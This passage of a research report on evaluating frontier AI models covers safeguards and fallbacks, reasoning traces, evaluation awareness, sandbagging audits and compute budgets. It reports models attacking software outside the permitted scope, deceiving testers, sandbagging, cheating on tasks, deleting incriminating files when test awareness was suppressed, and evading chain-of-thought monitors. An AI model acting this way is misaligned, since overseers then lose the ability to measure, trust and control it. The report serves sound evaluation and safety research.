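Refusals also distort comparisons between generations of models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, so its unadjusted scores can understate its ability, while its adjusted scores can make its improvement look enormous. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

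A helpful-only version avoids most of this guesswork, but it is a separately trained model and can be better or worse than the one on sale. OpenAI ran both on three new tests of biological prediction. The helpful-only version did better on two and worse on the third, where it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. Both versions missed the thresholds on all three. It is sensible to report the better result each time, as OpenAI did in at least one case, because the purpose is to find the most the model can do.

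Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that experts looking for dangerous biological abilities generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic did not directly compare the snapshot's performance with the final model's, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or holding back, though on too few tasks to change Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stays below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, so even a modest difference between versions could matter.

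### Versions given to outsiders

A tester with both protected and unprotected versions of a model can work out how much of a low score comes from the safeguards. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and what OpenAI calls a "railfree" version. SecureBio received four versions of Astra: a pre-release capability checkpoint, a checkpoint OpenAI calls "bio-railfree", meaning helpful-only in biology, and two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the capability tests. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

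Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AISI tested it with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found that in simulations the model attacked software outside the permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The test shows behaviour that OpenAI's standard safeguards have to block, but does not measure how often customers would see it. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said that switching off classifiers is standard in its cyber tests and acknowledged that these conditions differ from what the public gets.

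The same question came up again in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, includes OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access.

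Stricter safeguards are a good reason to doubt that every subscriber can now break into hardened networks. They don't show that the model lacks the skill, because a classifier filters what passes between the model and the user without changing what the model can do. OpenAI could dispute that the model has the skill by showing that training after the tested checkpoint made it less capable.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

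In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of advanced AI. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic launched it only for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the next release kept this arrangement.

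Most outsiders can therefore test only Fable. When one of Fable 5's classifiers triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Someone who tests Fable's hacking skills in these apps mostly measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic confirms that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both on tests of skills such as exploit development.

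API users get a different result. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason, and an automatic grader could easily record the block as a failed attempt. If a tester turns on the fallback, the score rises from near zero to that of Opus 4.8, but neither score measures Fable's own capabilities.

The problem can also affect tests on harmless subjects. Anthropic designed the classifiers for broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Some questions in an ordinary biology benchmark may therefore go to Opus 4.8, and a tester who doesn't check the fallback notices will report the combined results of two models. Astra's behavior can also vary by customer, because OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens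 from an ordinary account could plausibly be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter Astra than most people use.

### Changes the tester cannot see

A developer can change the system behind an interface at any time. When demand is high, it could save computing power by serving a compressed copy of the model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits, or by sending some requests to a weaker model. It could also update the weights, the instructions or the classifiers during a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models, to the software around them and to users' behaviour can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

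Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that developers had complained earlier that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which they said had made it perform worse.

The policy that gave Goldman's article its title went further, because Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers without telling the user. It covered requests for help with developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. In the original system card, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering instead of switching to another model, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a fixed pattern added to the activations to push behaviour in one direction),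 or fine-tuning a small set of weights. Willison also quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that losing access to leading models in an underhand way was appalling. Anthropic reversed the policy the next day, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Under the new arrangement, recorded in the system card's changelog for 11 June, these requests visibly fall back to an Opus model.

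The 0.03% figure is for average traffic, and an evaluator's requests are very different. Someone testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development would ask about training pipelines and distributed computing, which were on Anthropic's list. The hidden safeguard could have affected a large part of such a test, and the low score would have looked like evidence that the model posed little danger in this field. A visible fallback is better because the tester knows that Opus answered and won't mistake the result for the underlying model's score, although that model remains untested.

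### Replication and fixed versions

Suppose one team measures a success rate of 60%, and a month later another team repeats the test with the same tasks and harness and gets 50%. The difference could be chance, or the developer could have changed the model. It could also have served a weaker model for some of the requests. If the full model scores S₁, the substitute scores S₂, and the substitute handles a share q of the tasks, the expected score is

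(1 − q) × S₁ + q × S₂.

If S₁ is 60%, S₂ is 20% and q is a quarter, this comes to 50%. Running more tasks will only make the estimate of the mixture more precise.

Long tasks are more likely to be affected, because a model acting on its own sends many requests in one run. If the substitute answers one request in 20 at random, the chance that it answers at least one of 20 requests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single mistake by the substitute can spoil the whole run.

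Developers' own tables can have this problem too. OpenAI notes that the scores it shows for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the scores it published at launch. Astra's system card therefore doesn't always show how much better Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol was at launch.

The simplest remedy is a fixed version, with an identifier that always refers to the same weights and settings. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat their tests and developers cannot pick the runs that went best. The identifier also has to cover the classifiers and any steering, because Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have changed Fable 5's answers without changing its name. Access to a fixed version can also end for reasons outside the developer's control. According to an archive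 page, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, following a US export-control directive.

Developers can reasonably object to freezing the whole system during a test, because they need to update their classifiers the same day someone finds a jailbreak. They could instead keep the weights fixed and version the safeguards separately, so that the evaluator can see what changed and rerun the affected tasks.

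A signed record would show which version produced each answer. The developer's server would attach a cryptographically signed statement to every response, listing a fingerprint of the weights (a short code computed from them), the settings and the safeguards in force. Any later change to the record would be detectable, so two teams with different scores could check whether they had tested the same thing. Fable's interface already provides a small part of this record by showing in the response when a fallback model has answered. But a signature proves only who made the statement, and a dishonest developer could sign a false one. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs might let outsiders check whether the statement is true. Charnock and colleagues discuss both as ways to give outsiders deeper access, but expect that they must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

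Without such records, a tester can repeat a set of control questions during the evaluation and watch for a change in the score. A tester comparing two separate batches needs nearly 400 questions in each to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 60% to 50%. General questions would also have missed Anthropic's hidden safeguard, because it applied only to AI development.

The tester also needs notice of changes, because even a perfect record of last month's model is a poor guide to this month's. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. They propose a new review after a major change, and automatic monitoring for smaller changes in the interface's behaviour or settings. This would be much better than leaving a report on a website, with no sign that it is out of date, long after the company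 has replaced the model it describes.

### Why developers restrict versions

The main reason is misuse. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers develop chemical or biological weapons. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator with bad intentions could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its safeguards have to cover both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The model can take such actions even when the tester is trustworthy, as AISI learned when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations.

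Anthropic gives a different reason for restricting help with AI development. It worries that such help could speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the motive is also partly competitive and describes that motive as legitimate too. In a post that Goldman quotes, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research, so the field would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

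The danger of misuse is a strong reason not to sell helpful-only models to the public, but a much weaker reason not to lend one to a few vetted testers under tight security. OpenAI's arrangements with METR and SecureBio show that a developer can do this. Anthropic's worry about rival developers is an even weaker reason to keep evaluators out, because it does not apply to evaluators that don't build advanced models of their own.

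## Reasoning traces, activations and weights

Testers often cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it lacked the skill, misread the task or held back, even when they have a fixed version with its safeguards off. They therefore look for evidence inside the model. The raw chain of thought is the easiest to share because it is ordinary text, while activations and weights require deeper access.

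### What a reasoning trace adds

Suppose a model fails to break into a test server and reports only that the attack did not work. If its chain of thought shows that it stopped because it considered the attack harmful, the tester needs a helpful-only version. If it shows that the model mistook a network fault for a defence, the tester should repair the harness and run the task again. If it shows that the model tried four sensible attacks and made a technical mistake in each, the failure is evidence that its ability is limited. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the chain of thought can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit.

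METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces when it evaluated the model in August 2025. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR had three weeks and could see the model's reasoning in some of its assessments. METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these failures were real. It used a monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini to check 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. People at METR also read some of the traces and noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, though in other runs it named the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

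How much 789 clean runs prove depends on the monitor. Suppose it flagged none of them. By the same calculation as for repeated failures, the rate of flagged runs is then below about 0.38%, with 95% confidence. But if the model sandbags in a share p of its runs and the monitor catches a share r of those, the bound applies to p × r, so

p < 0.38% / r.

The upper bound on how often the model sandbags is 0.43% of runs if the monitor catches 90% of cases, and 7.6% if it catches 5%. Testers can estimate that share only from models they have instructed or trained to sandbag, and a model that sandbags without being made to may be harder or easier to catch.

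METR therefore relied on other evidence as well as the monitor. It thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities, because GPT-5's scores followed the existing trend and faking them consistently would have required an unlikely leap in ability. OpenAI had also assured METR that no training had directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR acknowledged that it had not used rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and that models closer to dangerous levels might need stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. Its conclusion about GPT-5 was reasonable, but depended largely on the model being too weak to deceive its testers, which will not be true of every later model.

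Traces also help testers find cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases. The way testers count these cases can determine the result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of software tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those runs. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A tester who could not recognise the cheating could have counted it as success and reported more than 270 hours.

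### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better, or deliberately do worse (sandbag), when it expects to be graded. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release with limited access to its reasoning. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model acted deceptively in 2.46% of samples, about half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3. It reasoned about how the environment would be graded in 48% of samples, and recognised a test of its honesty or ethics in 14%. In some tests, which used scenarios built to tempt it, the model also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

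Apollo first reported that GPT-5 showed less awareness of being evaluated in the samples where it deceived, and took this as a sign that awareness made the model behave better. Apollo later improved its graders, adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment and withdrew that interpretation. The correlation came from differences between the environments.

For example, suppose a model recognises the test in 500 of 1,000 runs in one environment and deceives in 1% of runs, whether or not it recognises the test. In a second environment, it recognises the test in only 50 of 1,000 runs and deceives in 10%, again regardless of awareness. Across both environments, the model deceives in 10 of the 550 runs where it recognises the test (1.8%) and in 100 of the 1,450 where it does not (6.9%). The combined figures make awareness appear to prevent most of the deception, although it has no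 effect in either environment.

Apollo Research still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. A trace can show that a model recognised a test, but not what it would have done if it hadn't. Apollo proposed varying how obviously artificial the test environments are, or directly inserting or suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Changing the environment requires only black-box access, while suppressing awareness inside the model requires much more access.

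### How far testers can trust traces

A clean trace is good evidence only if the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task and cannot easily choose what to leave out. METR's research in 2025 supported the first condition. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

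OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from what it sees of the model's work. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling the change a "substantial decrease".

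OpenAI's system card for Astra also includes tests by Britain's AISI. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of about half an hour, compared with less than four minutes for Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. AISI could generally understand Astra's written reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

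Of this evidence, OpenAI's sandbagging tests matter most for dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do worse on purpose and checked whether a monitor that read only their reasoning would notice. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on a test of dangerous knowledge but missed most of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which saw the whole run, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on that test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. In another test, Astra could make its reasoning less informative on request, so a misaligned model might also distort the tests that measure monitorability.

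Astra's traces may still have some value. Most of these tests told the model to evade its monitors, so they measure whether it can evade them, not whether it tends to. When OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems that required written reasoning, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and made no claim about its overall monitorability. However, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it about a monitor without asking it to evade one.

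Some people at OpenAI are more worried than the company's summary suggests. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, as "deeply worried" by the trend, because monitoring the chain of thought has no good substitute yet. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, said he feared that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it did not like, though this is a suspicion rather than a test result. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further, until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all.

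A reasoning trace in which a model plans to fail is still strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of such a plan is now weaker evidence against it, especially on short questions that a model can answer without written reasoning. Multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge are therefore more exposed than long cyberattacks, which take many steps. But testers of long attacks need access to the reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of the user-facing reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs with Astra. Even when provided, these summaries are a poor replacement for the raw text.

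METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

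### Suppressing awareness in the activations

With access to activations, a tester can try to remove a model's recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The tests measured whether the model would misbehave, not whether it had a dangerous skill. A tester could use the same approach on capability tests to look for skills that a model hides when it recognises that it is being tested.

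The first step is to find a pattern in the activations that represents being in a test. Anthropic wrote pairs of prompts, one of which told the model, for example, that it was undergoing testing and the other that it was having a conversation. It recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other:

v = h(test) − h(conversation).

Here h stands for the activations, and v is the direction in which they differ. Anthropic then ran the evaluation again and pushed the activations the opposite way at every token:

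h′ = h − αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, the push has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. Anthropic adjusted α by hand and excluded garbled transcripts from the results.

Anthropic tested four activation directions derived from paired prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into patterns people can label. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The tests used several sets of scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to act unethically.

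| Scenarios | How often the unmodified model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations, such as deleting incriminating files | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%; in most cases 1–5% or none |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A black-box tester who saw no misbehaviour in the 100 temptations could calculate, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 3% for scenarios of that kind. That would be right for the model as tested, but the rate rose to 8–9% when Anthropic suppressed the most influential directions. This was the highest of 14 results, so it may overstate the effect.

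Strong interference might make any model behave badly, so Anthropic also pushed the activations along ten random directions from the autoencoder. These reduced the model's mentions of a test by less and produced no misbehaviour, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation. Anthropic could not rule out that some of its chosen directions combined recognition of a test with something related to ethics, in which case it would have suppressed both.

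One example suggests that activations can reveal something a reasoning trace does not. Sonnet 4.5 was given a chance to delete incriminating files during a maintenance period, and it refused without mentioning a test. With one of the test-related directions in its activations suppressed, it deleted the files. Awareness of being tested may therefore have influenced the refusal without appearing in the text. But the modified model did not discuss the deletion before carrying it out, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

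Anthropic also checked whether these patterns predicted misbehaviour when it left the activations unchanged. It used 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model and found that, in responses that did not mention a test, the patterns predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The effect is worth taking seriously, but it explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

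Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often in the artificial temptations than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any suppression (about 11% of the time). Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and partly on real improvement. It added that recognising a test need not involve a plan to deceive, since an obvious test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

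Limited internals can reveal some awareness too. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 by exaggerating the differences between their logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits).

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = 1 doubles its difference from the old one. The amplified model mentioned being in a test more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where the unamplified Sonnet 4.5 had not. The method needs only the logits of both models, so a developer could in principle offer it through a grey-box interface without exposing activations.

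### What evaluators conclude without activations

Apollo Research also tested Sonnet 4.5 and, according to Fortune (2025), could not rule out that the low rates of deception were at least partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's experiment did not remove this doubt, but it gave some indication of how much difference awareness might make.

The doubt has grown with newer models. Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded, as quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because of its higher rates of awareness of being tested. Black-box tests can still catch misbehaviour when it occurs. AISI used them to catch Astra attacking software outside the permitted scope, even though the model often considered whether the environment was simulated.

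Developers have had to discount their own tests too. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model clearly recognised many of them as tests, and Anthropic expected it recognised others without saying so. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. That finding is more useful than an outsider's report that the model behaved well, because someone who sees only the outputs can't tell how much awareness affected the model's behaviour.

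Anthropic recommended in 2025 that white-box audits become a standard part of safety evaluation before release. The recommendation is good, but the evidence above comes from a company examining its own model. Outsiders without the same access have to rely on the developer's account of what the internals show.

### Retraining models that hold back

Because fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities, it offers a more direct test of whether a model is performing below its ability. To find out how well this test works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They can make such models by password-locking, which trains a model to perform badly unless its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers can measure the model's full ability with the trigger, then withhold the trigger and see whether a tester finds the hidden abilities.

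Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models in 2024 to study whether testers could recover hidden abilities, and Hofstätter and colleagues did related work in *The Elicitation Game* in 2025. Recovering an ability does not by itself prove that the model was hiding it. Testers trying to identify sandbagging must also avoid accusing models that are merely weak, and few studies had tested whether they could.

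In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a blue team could identify sandbagging models. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team did not know how many sandbagged or how the red team had trained them. Marks and colleagues had run a similar blind audit for a model's hidden objective earlier in 2025. Taylor and colleagues went further by letting the red team make models that weren't sandbagging look suspicious, so that guessing too freely would lead the blue team to wrong answers.

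To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when it received the trigger. An innocent model could not score more than five points below the model the red team had made it from on any test. The five tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting a pattern such as deception in a model's activations. It could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. For each phase, the blue team estimated how likely it was that each model sandbagged.

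| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate without training | Blue team's estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, but weak for its apparent size | 95% | 95% |

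The blue team's verdict on a model counted as correct if it gave at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to a model that was sandbagging, or at most 50% to one that was not. The team got one of the five models right without training and two with it, both worse than guessing. In the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed, even though Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it gave a 92% chance of sandbagging on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging, but only 75% on the hacking challenges, where it was.

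### Detection by level of access

Black-box methods failed most clearly. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the real mistakes of a weaker model, so reading them did not help. Prompts sometimes raised scores, including an eight-point gain that helped expose Oak, but they also led to suspicion of models that were not sandbagging. In an easier trial game, where the red team made little effort to fool its opponents, these methods mostly worked and missed only one sandbagger. Success on simple examples may therefore be weak evidence of how a method would do against a model that hides its abilities well.

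Activations gave better information, but the blue team did not know how much to trust it. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests. They also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team had no reliable way to decide what score should count as suspicious. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied more on the probes. Testers with only white-box access can therefore misjudge a model even when they have accurate evidence.

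Training worked best. A single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The blue team used this to catch Cedar and to lower its suspicion of Maple, but ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, or train Yew at all. Later analysis showed that with this training it probably could have caught Oak and cleared Yew, correcting two of its three remaining mistakes. Time mattered as much as access, because the blue team already had permission to run the training.

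The training had to use the same kind of task the model was holding back on. Training on other tests did not reliably remove the sandbagging, and neither did training the model to stop refusing requests. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities. A tester who wants to know whether a model can design a new pathogen may have no correct example to train on, and may not want to create one.

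Training also improved the scores of some models that had not been hiding any ability, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding one. Suppose a model scores 40% before training and 65% afterwards. The extra 25 points could come from an ability it had been hiding, or from learning the answer format or something about the task. Evaluators have to separate these explanations to find out whether the model deceives its testers. But if an attacker could do the same training, the model is above a capability threshold of 60% under either explanation, so evaluators who are only checking that threshold don't need to separate them.

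For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even though the training detects sandbagging imperfectly. An external evaluator could do the same without having the weights, through a grey-box interface that allows supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning access is therefore especially useful for supporting claims that a model lacks a capability. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025) to argue that attacks using a model's internal state, which require deeper access, give more robust results than black-box queries alone.

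### False alarms and planted behaviour

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1 model in 20 sandbags, and a probe flags 90% of the models that sandbag and 10% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 that sandbag and 95 of the 950 that don't, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. A developer that delayed a release after each alarm would usually delay a model that wasn't sandbagging, and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

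Nobody knows the true share of models that sandbag, and the contest was too small to provide reliable error rates for a detector. It used ten models, including those in the trial game, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Several other probes and methods looked promising afterwards, but the researchers tried them already knowing which models were sandbagging.

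The red team's rules also made the contest artificial in ways that could help either side. The red team was allowed to train a model directly to hold back, so the model did not have to reason about its plan in text that a monitor could read. A model that developed sandbagging through ordinary training might have to think about when to do it, which could make it easier to catch. But the red team was not allowed to use training to defeat the white-box detectors. A dishonest developer could do so, and the probes might do worse against its models.

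For a similar reason, retraining may not reveal hidden skills. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that someone planted, and a single correct example may be enough to break it. A model that sandbags because of its own goals might resist the training or return to sandbagging on the next task. A score that stays low after retraining is still better evidence of inability than a low score obtained from prompts. But until researchers can study models that learned to sandbag without being taught, that evidence depends on the assumption that hidden skills respond to training in such models as they did in password-locked ones.

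## Computing budget, test tasks and time

In the sandbagging contest, the blue team was short of time rather than access. An evaluator with every kind of access to a model can still lack the money to run it long enough, tasks hard enough to challenge it, or time to do the work properly.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack with probability p each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

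1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2% and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Evaluators often make far fewer attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), used five per task, and METR uses six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With five attempts, a tester has only about a 10% chance of seeing this model succeed at least once. The model would usually score zero, even though an attacker with 50 attempts could probably get it to succeed.

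The formula uses the success rate on a single task, so substituting an average over many tasks can be misleading. If a model always solves 1 task in 50 and never solves the others, its average is 2%, but 50 attempts at every task will solve only 2% of them. Real models fall between this extreme and having the same success rate on every task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in the last group half the time, its average would be 50%. From that average, the formula would predict that six attempts at each task solve 98% of the tasks, but the true figure would be about 66%.

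Failures on repeated attempts at the same task can also be correlated, for example if the model keeps returning to the same wrong idea. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers within a run, and ended the run when a separate model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. On three of their benchmarks, 92% to 100% of runs without feedback ended this way. Answers from separate runs should vary more than answers within one run, but a model with a fixed misconception may repeat it in both. Outside the laboratory, a defender who notices the first attempt can also block the next 49.

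### Larger token budgets

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much more models achieve with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds four points, for example, a 20-point gain takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget.

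McFadyen and colleagues used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, again with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, though a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving. Even so, the test did not measure the most that any of these models can do.

The computing budget can considerably change how dangerous a model appears. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 hours for the best current models. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about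 60% faster at the higher limit.

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the capability threshold were a 20% success rate, the tester's budget would determine whether the model reached it.

A fixed limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model it tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with 100 million tokens who made ten attempts of 10 million each would therefore expect to see only failures, while three attempts of 33 million might produce a success. If p(b) is the chance of success with b tokens, then splitting a total budget B equally among k independent attempts gives

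1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k.

More attempts help only if each one is long enough to have a reasonable chance of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, McFadyen and colleagues found that replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain was three percentage points, and three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts.

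On some tests, a larger computing budget barely improves results. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On one programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can in programming, hacking and mathematics. It may therefore help less with questions about laboratory practice, because the model cannot do the experiment to check its advice.

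Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In its tests and AISI's, this cost first fell as the budget grew, then rose as more of the money went into attempts that had already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money, but it is a poor limit for testing an inability claim, because a well-funded attacker may pay ten times the lowest cost for one important break-in.

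### Five solutions for $220,000

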